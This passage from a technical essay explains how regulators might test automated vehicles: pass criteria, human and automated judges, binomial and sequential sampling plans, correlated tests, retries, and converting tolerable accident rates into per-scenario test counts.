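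RSS can also pass poor driving. Myers and Saigol point out that people reduce risks before anyone has behaved unreasonably. For example, drivers usually avoid stopping just after a blind bend, even though others are responsible for not hitting them. Myers and Saigol found nothing in RSS that covered this. The distance rule also doesn't limit how long a vehicle may hold others up. Behind a cyclist at 13 km/h, the first set of values gives a minimum distance of about 7.7 metres, so a vehicle could stay 8 metres behind for half an hour without breaking the rule.

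Mobileye claims that a vehicle following RSS will never cause an accident. That claim holds only if the rules' assumptions, including those about braking, are met and the vehicle correctly perceives its surroundings. The company treats perception errors as a separate problem.

### A panel of people

Human judges can recognise a sensible exception that no one wrote down, such as a vehicle crossing a line to give a cyclist room. But they also disagree with each other. Mobileye observes that two people will agree on whether there is a car ahead, but may not agree on whether the vehicle should have yielded to it.

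In *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025), an annotator with over five years of research experience compared the paths of trained drivers with alternatives from a fixed collection. When the choice was between keeping to the lane and making progress, the annotator preferred the driver's path in 92% of 663 pairs. When the paths differed only in how much progress they made, the annotator preferred the driver's path in 60% of 503 pairs. The second result would be hard to turn into a rule. It is also unclear whether another judge would have made the same choices, because the researchers used only one annotator. They also discarded the most ambiguous pairs, which would not be possible in an approval test.

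A panel can wrongly fail a vehicle that brakes for something its sensors have detected but people cannot yet see. It can also fail a reasonable decision because a crash followed, since people who know how a run ended find it hard to judge what the vehicle should have predicted. It can wrongly pass a smooth drive that looks safe on video even though the log shows that the vehicle came within a few centimetres of a pedestrian.

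Myers and Saigol rejected manual review as the main method because it is too subjective and would take too long. Time matters less for a small series of tests. If three people each spent five minutes on each of 1,000 tests, the review would take 250 person-hours, which is manageable for a regulator, but reviewing a million simulations this way would not be feasible. A panel could also agree beforehand which behaviours are acceptable in each scenario, and a computer could then check for them. Hindsight would then not influence the verdict, and the manufacturer would know what to expect.

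### Context that the test leaves out

London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, object to performance standards of this kind altogether. Brake standards work because engineers know in advance the conditions in which brakes must perform. With ordinary cruise control, the driver decides whether the road is suitable, but an automated vehicle has to recognise for itself what situation it is in and which norms apply. London and Danks doubt that anyone can write a performance standard for such a vehicle, because no one can list all the situations beforehand.

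A short description of the cyclist test can omit details that affect what counts as a pass. Drawing on earlier research, *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) treats a cyclist as uncomfortable after being followed for about 10 seconds and a driver as impatient after 15. If a test ends after eight seconds, a vehicle that waits for a safe chance to overtake looks the same as one that will never overtake. A queue behind the vehicle or a junction just ahead might also change what the vehicle should do.

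Designers can add such details, but there will always be others. How serious this is depends on the operational design domain. London and Danks compare a lorry that travels between a few fixed distribution points with the same lorry delivering to any address in a city. A designer might be able to list most of what matters on the fixed routes, but much will remain unstated for the city, so a pass in the cyclist test there supports a narrower claim than "handles cyclists well". London and Danks would rather approve vehicles in stages, as regulators do with drugs, and monitor them closely in real traffic. This approach still needs criteria, because someone has to decide which of the monitored events were failures.

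### Automated judges

Recent research has tried to combine the consistency of rules with human judgement of context. Song and colleagues examined EPDMS, a widely used score that combines fixed rules on collisions, lane keeping, progress and comfort. A vehicle breaks the lane-keeping rule if it is more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds. Trained human drivers averaged only 0.90 to 0.92 out of 1, partly because they moved over for obstacles or slowed down out of caution. On the pairs of paths in the study's test set, chosen because context mattered, EPDMS agreed with the annotator only 41% of the time. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, agreed 76% of the time after training for the task, but it changed its answer in 18% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two paths.

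*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to select which of seven rules apply in a situation, then calculates the scores with ordinary code. When a vehicle in one clip entered the opposite lane to get past roadworks, EPDMS penalised it heavily, but DriveJudge gave it full marks. DriveJudge agreed with human labels on about 84% of 1,083 test clips, while EPDMS agreed on 44% to 67%, depending on the cut-off for a pass.

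That score is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that passed every clip would have scored 76.7%, the share that people had labelled as reasonable driving. The researchers had deliberately collected hard cases, so the error rate in ordinary tests would probably be lower. Each clip lasted only two seconds, so a judge could not tell from it whether a vehicle had followed a cyclist for too long.

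The wording of the instructions can also matter. In the *CARE-Drive* experiments, researchers asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to act as the driver behind a cyclist, with an oncoming car 8.5 seconds away. Given a list of human considerations and told to weigh both options, it chose to overtake in 93% of 30 runs. When the researchers asked for an explanation of only a few sentences, it never chose to overtake. The model was driving rather than judging, and newer models may be steadier. But if a judge were equally sensitive, the same vehicle could pass or fail depending on how long an explanation the judge was told to give. A regulator using an automated judge should fix the model version and the instructions in advance, and measure the judge's errors on runs that people have already labelled.

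### How a faulty judge distorts the pass rate

Let p be the share of runs in which the system really fails, f the share of compliant runs that the judge marks as failures, and m the share of real failures that the judge misses. The share of runs recorded as failures, q, is on average

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If the system is perfect, p is zero, and a judge that wrongly fails 0.5% of compliant runs will give it an average score of 99.5%. Under the rule that allows ten failures in 1,000 tests, the system would still be approved about 99% of the time. But a stricter required pass rate needs a more accurate judge. If the regulator allowed only one failure, the same perfect system would be refused about 96% of the time.

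When the judge misses failures, a bad system is more likely to be approved. The earlier 12% chance of approval for a system that fails 1.5% of the time assumed a perfect judge. If the judge misses 40% of failures and makes no other errors, that chance rises to about 71%.

The two errors can also cancel out in the score. Suppose a system fails 10 of 1,000 runs, and the judge misses five of those failures and wrongly fails five good runs. The score is still correct, at 99%. But engineers investigating the recorded failures will find nothing wrong in half of them, and five real failures will go unexamined.

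If the error rates are known, the regulator can estimate the true failure rate as p = (q − f)/(1 − f − m), but the error rates are hard to find. If the judge wrongly fails five of 1,000 runs known to be compliant, the 95% confidence interval for f runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%. That interval is as wide as the 1% failure rate the regulator wants to check.

Having people re-examine every recorded failure takes little work, as there may be only a dozen, and it can catch most of the runs wrongly marked as failures. But doing only this favours the manufacturer, because each correction raises the measured pass rate. People also need to check the recorded passes for missed failures, and a small sample is not enough. If 990 runs were recorded as passes but 13 of them were really failures, a random check of 200 would miss all 13 about 5% of the time.

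## Choosing the number of tests and the failures allowed

Once a regulator has a pass criterion and a judge who applies it reliably, it must still choose how many tests the vehicle must take, N, and how many it may fail, c. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes how factories use the same two numbers to decide whether to accept a shipment of parts. An inspector picks N parts at random and accepts the shipment if no more than c are defective. In a vehicle test, the concrete scenarios correspond to the parts, and all the driving the vehicle will do corresponds to the shipment.

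The number of tests and the number of failures allowed both depend on the failure probability per scenario that the regulator will tolerate, which should be based on an acceptable accident rate. A limit of 1% keeps the arithmetic simple, but it would be much too high if "failure" meant a collision. The basic formulas assume that testers draw scenarios at random from those the vehicle will meet in operation, in proportion to how often they occur, and that the result of one test does not affect the next. If testers deliberately choose more of the rare, hard cases, they need a weighted calculation.

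### Plans that allow no failures

If a vehicle fails each random test with probability p, it passes one test with probability 1 − p. It passes N independent tests in a row with probability

(1 − p)^N

A vehicle that fails 1% of the time passes 100 tests in a row about 37% of the time, so 100 clean tests are weak evidence against such a vehicle. It passes 299 in a row slightly less than 5% of the time, and a worse vehicle does so even less often. After 299 clean tests, a regulator can therefore state at 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1%. For any target p and confidence level C, the number of tests must be at least

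N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

| Target failure probability | Clean tests for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At 95% confidence, the number of tests needed, N, is close to 3 divided by the target failure rate, so a target ten times lower needs ten times as many tests. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test* (2021) gives the numerator as 2.99 for 95% confidence and 9.21 for 99.99%, so cutting the chance of a wrong approval by a factor of 500 takes only about three times as many tests.

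The same reasoning works for distance driven. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) describe how it is used in ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. To find the required distance, the standard divides −ln(1 − C), where C is the confidence, by the acceptable number of events per kilometre. They put the confidence in the standard's example at 67% and calculate that 99% would require 4.6 times the distance. That ratio fits a starting confidence of 63%, which is the confidence reached when a vehicle drives the average acceptable distance between events once without having one. A system exactly at the acceptable limit would pass such a test 37% of the time.

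The number of tests in a plan means little without the claim they support. Gavin's *A Method to Compare the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, written at the US Department of Transportation, gives the example of 11 pedestrian-detection tests with no failures, which demonstrate 80% reliability at 90% confidence. The calculation is correct, but it rules out only vehicles that fail at least one time in five. Gavin also proposes a series of 425 tests, with one failure allowed, to demonstrate 85% reliability at 95% confidence. If each test counted as a complete trial, 30 tests with one failure allowed would be enough, and 424 passes in 425 would support a much stronger claim, that the failure probability is below about 1.1%. Gavin's number is larger because the calculation adjusts for a test period shorter than the average distance between crashes. An assessor therefore needs to know what one trial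 represents before comparing two plans.

### Allowing a few failures

Zero-failure plans are hard on good vehicles. One that fails 0.1% of the time, ten times better than a 1% target, passes the 299-test plan only about 74% of the time. The regulator can forgive a failure without weakening the claim, but has to ask for more tests in return. The probability of at most c failures in N tests is the sum, for every k from 0 to c, of

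[N! / (k!(N − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

The regulator sets p to 1% and increases N until this sum falls to 5%. This takes 473 tests if one failure is allowed, 628 if two are, and 1,693 if ten are. The vehicle that fails 0.1% of the time now has a 92% chance of passing if one failure is allowed and 97% if two are.

The required pass rate falls as the number of tests rises, from 100% for the 299-test plan to 99.8% for the 473-test plan and 99.4% for the 1,693-test plan. It approaches 99% but never reaches it, because a plan must always leave some margin for luck. A regulator therefore cannot set the required pass rate before choosing the number of tests.

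The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate p after testing is finished. If a vehicle has passed 99 of 100 tests, the assessor tries higher and higher values of p until the chance of one failure or none has fallen to 5%. That happens at about 4.7%, the exact binomial upper bound at 95% confidence. With the same 99% pass rate, the bound is 1.7% for 1,000 tests, as mentioned earlier, and about 1.2% for 10,000 tests.

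Many people learn a shortcut based on the normal curve, which adds a margin to the observed failure rate to get an upper bound. It works poorly when there are few failures, which is the usual situation in safety testing. For 99 passes in 100, it gives an upper bound of 2.6%, which is much too low. For 100 passes in 100, it gives zero, whereas the exact bound is 3.0%.

### The regulator's risk and the maker's risk

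A vehicle that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 58% chance of meeting the rule "at least 990 passes in 1,000", because it averages ten failures in 1,000 tests and the rule allows ten. Meeting the rule therefore doesn't guarantee that a vehicle fails less than 1% of the time. To support that claim at 95% confidence with 1,000 tests, the regulator could allow at most four failures.

A plan can give the wrong answer in two ways. The regulator's risk is the chance of approving a bad system, and the maker's risk is the chance of rejecting a good one. In factory inspection these are called the consumer's risk and the producer's risk, and the *Acceptance Sampling Manual* ties each to its own level of quality. A regulator likewise has to choose two failure rates, one at which a vehicle counts as bad and a lower one at which it counts as good.

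An operating characteristic curve shows both risks. It plots the probability of approval against the vehicle's true failure probability. These are points on the curves of five plans:

| True failure probability | 299 tests, no failures allowed | 628 tests, two allowed | 1,000 tests, four allowed | 1,693 tests, ten allowed | 1,000 tests, ten allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
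| 0.2% | 55% | 87% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% | 44% | 77% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 3% | 5% | 58% |
| 1.5% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 12% |

A perfect plan would approve every vehicle with a failure rate below 1% and refuse every vehicle above it, so its curve would drop vertically at 1%. Real curves slope, and more tests make them steeper. The plans with 299 and 1,693 tests are equally unlikely to approve a vehicle that fails 1% of the time, but one that fails 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of approval under the shorter plan and 77% under the longer one. The 990-in-1,000 rule is very likely to approve the 0.5% vehicle, but it also often approves bad vehicles.

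The number of tests a plan needs depends heavily on the gap between the failure rates of good and bad vehicles. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* warns that ignoring this gap gives a flawed picture of the risk. If "bad" means failing 1% of the time and "good" means 0.1%, a regulator can use 628 tests to keep the risks of approving a bad vehicle and rejecting a good one to 5% each. If vehicles that fail 0.5% of the time also deserve approval, the same protection takes about 3,140 tests, with 22 failures allowed. The maker can also reduce its risk of rejection by building a better vehicle, since one that fails 0.01% of the time has a 97% chance of passing the 299-test plan.

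The maker's risk adds up when a vehicle has to pass several plans. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a zero-failure programme at the University of Michigan, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They tested 14 driving skills, such as responding to a cut-in or turning left across traffic, with 33 to 99 cases for each skill and three runs of each case. A collision in any run meant that the vehicle failed the case, the skill and the whole test. The open-source driving system Autoware.Universe passed six of the 14 skills in simulation.

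That system was far from good enough, with collisions in over half of the runs for some skills. But a much better vehicle could also fail. Fourteen skills with at least 33 cases each make at least 1,386 runs. If a vehicle collided in one run in 1,000, independently each time, it would complete all of them without a collision at most 25% of the time. A regulator may want a test of basic skills to be this strict, but should calculate the chance of passing before announcing the rule.

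US and UN rules on automatic emergency braking treat occasional failures differently. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), carmakers wanted several attempts at each test, with five successes in seven runs, for example, counting as a pass, because performance varies between runs. The agency refused and kept its requirement that the car never touch the target. It argued that this was practicable because one tested vehicle had already met the requirements, but a carmakers' association replied that even this vehicle had touched the target in at least one run of the most demanding test.

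Requiring five successes in seven runs is lenient. A car that collides with the test target in 30% of runs would pass about 65% of the time, but would complete seven runs without a collision only 8% of the time. The American rule doesn't limit how many runs the agency may do, and the maker's risk of failing grows with each run. A car that fails 1% of runs has a 93% chance of completing seven without a failure, but only a 37% chance of completing 100. At the UN, the carmakers' international association supported a statistical approach to unsuccessful braking tests, according to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs. The UN rule now allows up to 10% of runs in some categories to fail.

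### The burden of proof

A regulator also has to decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Myers and Saigol describe two starting assumptions. The regulator can presume that the vehicle is unsafe, meaning that severe outcomes occur at the acceptable rate or more often, and approve it only if the tests contradict this. Or the regulator can presume that the vehicle is safe, meaning that severe outcomes occur at the acceptable rate or less often, and refuse approval only if the tests contradict that.

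With 1,000 tests and a target failure rate of 1%, the number of failures allowed depends heavily on whether the vehicle is presumed safe or unsafe. At the usual 5% significance level, a vehicle presumed unsafe can pass with at most four failures. One presumed safe can have up to 15, because it takes 16 to make chance an implausible explanation. A result between five and 15 failures isn't strong enough evidence to overturn either presumption, so the presumption decides the outcome. A rule that simply allows ten failures falls inside this range and doesn't correspond to either presumption.

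For rare, severe outcomes, the inconclusive range can cover almost every result. Myers and Saigol consider 10 million simulated runs with a target of 10⁻⁷ per test, based on an estimate of the rate of fatal crashes in the UK. A vehicle exactly at the target would have one severe outcome on average. The probability that it would have none is 0.37, which is far too high for a result of zero to show that a vehicle is safe. Showing that would take about 30 million runs without a severe outcome, even for a perfect vehicle.

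Myers and Saigol's calculation for the opposite presumption needs a correction. They give a probability of 0.18 for a vehicle with two severe outcomes and conclude that this could well happen by chance. The conclusion is right, but 0.18 is the probability of exactly two such outcomes, and a significance test normally uses the probability of two or more, which is 0.26. The probability is 0.08 for three or more and 0.02 for four or more, so the regulator could reject the vehicle at the 5% level only after four severe outcomes. With zero to three, neither presumption can be rejected, a slightly wider range than the zero to two that Myers and Saigol report.

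Presuming safety is therefore risky when tests are few compared with the target. A vehicle with three times the acceptable rate of severe outcomes would have three or fewer of them in 10 million runs about 65% of the time, and so escape rejection. Fewer runs would make rejection even less likely, and no runs would make it impossible, so the maker would have an incentive to keep the test programme short. If vehicles are presumed unsafe, the maker benefits from more testing, because only more tests can show that a safe vehicle is safe.

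The case for presuming safety is that requiring proof of it can keep a very good vehicle off the road for years while people die in crashes it would have avoided. This argument depends on the vehicle being better than the drivers it replaces, which is what the tests were supposed to establish. A regulator might still presume safety for minor faults, where a mistaken approval does little harm, and require proof for serious ones. Myers and Saigol suggest looking at less serious events, such as reduced safety margins, when severe ones are too rare to count.

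### Stopping early or carrying on

So far N has been fixed in advance. But a maker whose vehicle fails one test near the end of a 299-test series will want to add tests rather than start again, and a regulator who sees a vehicle fail ten of its first 50 tests will want to stop. Zhao and colleagues list the lack of a stopping rule among the open problems of scenario-based testing, and argue that such a rule should depend on how much residual risk the assessor will accept.

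Extending a test after a failure makes it easier to pass by luck, even if the longer test is itself a valid plan. Suppose a maker tries the 299-test plan and, after a failure, continues to 473 tests with one failure allowed, then to 628 with two. Each plan alone gives a vehicle that fails 1% of the time about a 5% chance of passing. Together they give it about a 9% chance, because each extension is another opportunity to pass. If the maker could keep extending the test without limit, the vehicle would eventually pass. Betschinske and colleagues warn that such extensions make the true error rate higher than the stated one.

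Sequential tests allow a decision after every run and account for the results being checked repeatedly. The best known is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypothetical vehicles, say a good one that fails 0.1% of the time and a bad one that fails 1%. The tester keeps a score of how many times more probable the results so far would be for the good vehicle than for the bad one. The score starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure divides it by ten.

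To keep both risks near 5%, the regulator approves the vehicle if the score reaches 19 and refuses it if the score falls to 1/19. A vehicle with no failures needs 326 passes for approval, slightly more than in the 299-test plan, but a single failure no longer ends the test. Each failure adds about 254 passes to the number required, so approval after two failures takes 837 tests. The regulator refuses the vehicle if it fails twice within the first 185 tests. The good vehicle needs about 400 tests on average, compared with 628 in a fixed plan with similar risks, although an unlucky one can need many more.

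This saving depends on choosing the two hypothetical vehicles properly. Betschinske and colleagues explain that Wald's error rates are exact only for vehicles that match one of the two. The regulator can still limit the chance of approving a vehicle worse than the acceptable limit, provided that both hypothetical vehicles are at that limit or better. The researchers criticise an earlier proposal for driver-assistance systems that broke this condition by comparing a barely acceptable system with a worse one. That proposal needed less driving than the standard plan but did not keep the chance of approving an unacceptable system down to the intended level.

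Newer methods, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes as anytime-valid, let the tester stop at any time and for any reason, including a lack of money. Wald's score becomes one of these methods if the tester removes the lower limit and requires a score of 20 for approval. A vehicle that fails at least 1% of the time then has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the test continues. This adds little testing here, since a vehicle with no failures needs 332 passes.

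The same idea gives a confidence interval that stays valid as the tester updates it while results come in. According to *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures* (2025), a tester can reject a hypothetical value as soon as it falls outside this interval. For a 1% target, the regulator would approve the vehicle once the whole interval was below 1%. The regulator has to choose the method before testing starts, because the stated error rate no longer holds if the maker can choose between a fixed plan and a sequential one after seeing some results.

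### Tests that repeat each other

All these numbers are correct only if the tests are independent, and tests that repeat a scenario can be far from independent. If a vehicle always fails in 1% of scenarios and never in the others, a tester who draws 1,000 scenarios and runs each one once will almost certainly find a failure. But a tester who draws ten scenarios and runs each 100 times will find none about 90% of the time, because the last 99 runs of each scenario only repeat the first.

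Real systems and simulators vary a little, so repeated runs are not completely useless. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the results of runs in the same scenario are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With m runs of each scenario, N tests are worth roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten scenarios run 100 times each, even a low correlation of 0.1 gives 1,000/10.9, or about 92. If all 1,000 runs were clean, they would support a bound of roughly 3.2% on the failure probability, not the 0.3% that 1,000 independent tests would support. More runs of the same ten scenarios would hardly help, as even a million would be worth no more than 100 independent tests. The tester needs more scenarios.

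The bound can depend heavily on whether repeated runs of the same case count as independent tests. In the Michigan tests, Autoware.Universe had no collisions in any of its 36 cut-in cases, each run three times. If the cases had been a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate would be about 8.0% counting only the 36 cases as independent, or 2.7% counting all 108 runs. The right figure is probably somewhere between, because repeats of the same case did not always have the same result. In its left turns across traffic, the system had collisions in 2.56% of runs, which works out at seven of 273. Seven is not a multiple of three, so at least one case must have ended in a collision in some runs but not in others.

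The cut-in cases were not a random sample, however, since the researchers included more of the dangerous ones. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead bases its claim of 95% confidence on the assumption that a vehicle that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. The range of cases that count as similar is narrower for more dangerous cases. For cut-ins, the researchers set the chance of a hidden failure within that range to zero. This lets 36 cases cover the scenario, but the claimed confidence depends on the assumption being right. Li and colleagues' learned autopilots give a reason to doubt it, because they failed tests easier than ones they had passed.

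Tests of different scenarios can also be related. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why software failures cluster. A sudden change in driving conditions may cause a vehicle to make one mistake after another, or a failure may corrupt the software's internal state and make the next failure more likely. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) applies Bayesian methods to a nuclear safety system and finds that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. If failures cluster, a long series of tests without a failure may only mean that the testers have not yet met a cluster.

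Testers can check for some of these problems. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests using the turning point test to tell whether a test's results vary at random or depend on what happened before. A tester could repeat one scenario 100 times and record the vehicle's smallest gap to another car in each run. A run is a turning point if its gap is larger than both the one before and the one after, or smaller than both. Independent runs should produce about 65 turning points. If there are only 50, the gaps are probably drifting, perhaps because the software retains data from earlier runs.

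The paper's remedy is to start every test from exactly the same state, which for a vehicle would mean restarting the software each time. This makes the results easier to analyse but can hide faults. If a driving system gets worse after six hours of continuous use, a tester who restarts it every five minutes will miss the decline. Some tests should therefore start from states that occur in real driving, including those reached after long periods without a restart.

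Results sometimes vary between runs because of the simulator, not the vehicle. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, in which Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the scenarios they ran could give different results on different runs. The causes included bugs and the software that draws the images. Repeated runs help detect this variation, though they add little to the count of independent tests. A tester could repeat a small sample of scenarios to measure the variation and use the remaining runs for new scenarios.

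### Repeated attempts

Even a sound plan gives a bad vehicle some chance of passing. If that chance is 5% and the maker can try ten times with fresh, independent tests, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

A vehicle that passes on its tenth attempt without being changed is no better than when it failed, but its certificate looks exactly like one from a first attempt. The UN braking rule has the same effect on a smaller scale because it allows a second try at a failed run.

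Banning retries would be unreasonable, because makers are supposed to repair faults that tests reveal. A repaired vehicle is a different system, so earlier failures do not count against it in the same way. But a regulator may find it hard to tell a repair from a cosmetic change, particularly in a learned driving system, where retraining can alter millions of parameters without fixing the fault. The regulator can avoid this judgment by making each attempt harder than the one before.

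For example, the regulator could limit the chance of a lucky pass to 2.5% on the first attempt and halve that limit on each later one. However many times the maker tried, these chances would never add up to more than 5%. With a target failure rate of 1% and no failures allowed, the first attempt would need 368 clean tests, the second 437 and the third 505. Each further attempt would need about 69 more tests than the one before, a modest burden for a maker that has fixed the fault. If the regulator preferred to allow up to ten equally difficult attempts, each would need 528 clean tests.

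Either scheme works only if the regulator knows about every attempt. A maker with a simulator could run the official plan privately 100 times and submit the one series without failures. The regulator can prevent this by drawing the scenarios itself after the maker has submitted a fixed version of the software, and by running or witnessing the tests. It should also draw new scenarios for each attempt, so that the maker cannot pass just by training the system on the ones it failed.

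## Turning an acceptable accident rate into test thresholds

Regulators usually state tolerable harm as a rate over time, such as deaths per hour of driving, whereas test results are measured in failures per run. Converting one into the other requires an estimate of exposure, which is how often a vehicle encounters the situation being tested.

### From a rate per hour to a share of runs

Myers and Saigol do the conversion separately for each functional scenario:

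acceptable share of failures = tolerable rate per hour / times the scenario occurs per hour

Suppose the regulator tolerates 10⁻⁷ fatal events per hour, the indicative figure in the European Commission's regulation. The zero-failure formula then gives these numbers of tests:

| The vehicle meets the scenario | Fatal failures allowed | Clean tests for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Once an hour | 1 in 10 million runs | about 30 million |
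| Once in 50 hours | 1 in 200,000 runs | about 600,000 |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 runs | about 30,000 |

The system is allowed to fail at a higher rate in a rare scenario because vehicles meet that scenario less often on the road. The number of tests in each row is the number of times a vehicle would meet the scenario in 30 million hours of driving.

Some situations last too long to count as single events. If a vehicle spends a tenth of its time following lorries, the same tolerable rate allows 10⁻⁶ fatal failures per hour of following.

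Each of Myers and Saigol's severity limits applies to events of a given severity or worse. If a limit applied only to events of that exact severity, a system close to its limit for reduced safety margins could stay within it by colliding instead.

### Dividing the risk budget

The formula applies the limit to each functional scenario separately, so the total can exceed the tolerable rate. If 100 scenarios each reach the tolerable rate, the total is 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one death in 100,000 hours instead of one in ten million.

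Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found a similar omission in a worked example in ISO 21448. The example traces a harm back to a single hazardous behaviour, but most harms have several possible causes. For example, a sheet of ice falling from a lorry may hit the vehicle behind because that vehicle was following too closely or because it swerved badly. Putze and colleagues therefore add up the risk from every known combination of trigger, behaviour and dangerous event. The sum may be too high, because a crash is counted twice if two combinations occur together, but that error is on the safe side. Leaving out a combination that nobody has listed is more serious, because the sum may then be too low.

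A system can stay within the limit for every scenario and still exceed the tolerable total death rate, though a record with no failures partly hides this gap. Suppose a system completes every required test for all 100 scenarios, drawn in realistic proportions, without a death. Together these runs represent 30 million hours of driving, so they support a total death rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour for the listed scenarios, at 95% confidence. The gap matters once the regulator allows failures. A system with a death rate at half the limit in every scenario would cause deaths at 50 times the tolerable total rate, but it would probably pass every test if the tests were long enough and had a suitable allowance for failures.

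The regulator can close the gap by dividing the tolerable accident rate among the scenarios. If the vehicle must show with 95% confidence that it stays within each scenario's share, the total rate is also within the tolerable rate at 95% confidence. If the total were too high, the vehicle would exceed its share in at least one scenario, and it would pass that scenario's test at most 5% of the time.

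If 100 scenarios share the acceptable accident rate equally, each needs 100 times as many clean tests as it would if allotted the whole rate. A scenario that occurs every hour would need three billion. Unequal shares can require far fewer tests. With two scenarios, one that occurs hourly and one that occurs every 1,000 hours, equal shares require about 60 million clean tests in total. Giving the rare scenario only 3% of the acceptable rate reduces this to about 32 million. The rare scenario then needs a million tests instead of 60,000, but the common one needs 29 million fewer.

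BMW divided a budget in this way for its first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method with simplified numbers. Each hazard gets a provisional share, which the engineers may change as they learn how well the system performs. They can also accept a small risk, such as a tree falling between the vehicle and the car ahead, without doing anything about it. If the system can't meet the limit for a manoeuvre, they can remove the manoeuvre, as they do with automatic lane changes in one example. A regulator should require manufacturers to fix the shares before the final tests, so that they can't move budget to whichever scenario went badly.

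### One figure for the whole system

To combine the scenario results into one failure probability, Zhao and colleagues weight each by how often the scenario occurs:

overall failure probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p is the failure probability within a functional scenario, and w is that scenario's share of all the scenarios the vehicle meets, so the weights add up to 1. A plain average of test results instead weights each scenario by its share of the tests, which can be very misleading.

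Suppose that 99% of the situations a vehicle meets are cut-ins and 1% involve a cyclist emerging from behind a parked van. Testers run 500 tests of each situation on each of two systems. The table is based on the assumptions that the observed failure rates are exact and that someone dies in one of every 100,000 failed cut-ins and one of every ten failures with the cyclist.

| | System A | System B |
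|---|---|---|
| Failures in 500 cut-ins | 10 | 0 |
| Failures in 500 cyclist tests | 0 | 10 |
| Pass rate | 99% | 99% |
| Failures per million situations on the road | 19,800 | 200 |
| Deaths per million situations on the road | 0.2 | 20 |

The two systems have the same pass rate, but on the road A fails 99 times as often as B, and B kills about 100 times as many people as A. The weighted sum reflects the difference in failure rates but not the difference in deaths. To compare risk, the regulator also has to weight each failure by its consequences. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) does this by multiplying exposure, crash probability and severity, then summing over the operational design domain.

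### From failures to injuries

A failure harms someone only if it leads to a collision and the collision causes an injury. Werling and colleagues therefore multiply four numbers:

injuries per hour = scenarios per hour × chance of hazardous behaviour × chance of a collision × chance of injury

In one of their examples, a stopped vehicle juts into the lane, the car ahead steers around it, and the automated vehicle has to react in time. This happens once in 50 hours. Without a reaction, a collision is certain, and one such collision in ten is fatal. If the scenario's share of the budget is 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the system may fail to react in

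10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

of these encounters, or one in two million. Werling and colleagues put the evidence needed at about two million clean trials. That number comes from an estimate of the average failure probability, (failures + 1) / (trials + 2). Showing at 95% confidence that the system meets the limit would take about six million.

When the engineers simulated the first design, this scenario alone caused 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, over seven times the human rate for all scenarios combined. The risk came mainly from high speed, and the stopped vehicles appeared where the next lane was congested. The engineers therefore limited how much faster the vehicle could travel than the traffic beside it.

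The chance of injury depends heavily on how much a crash changes each vehicle's speed, which depends on the vehicles' masses. If a two-tonne car hits a stationary one-tonne car at 30 km/h and they move on together, the heavier car slows by 10 km/h and the lighter one speeds up by 20 km/h. If the two-tonne car hits a stationary 18-tonne lorry at the same speed and they move on together, the car slows by 27 km/h.

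The risk of injury also depends on the point of impact. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) fitted injury curves to crashes in the German database GIDAS. At 60 km/h, the chance of a severe or fatal injury was about 30% for impacts at the driver's cabin and below 20% for impacts at the front or back.

Published injury curves can contain errors that affect the result. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) points out that in one set of curves for rear-end crashes, the curve for injuries of any severity is too low to be consistent with those for more serious injuries when the speed changes by more than 85 km/h. An assessor should check that the chance of any injury never falls below the chance of a severe one.

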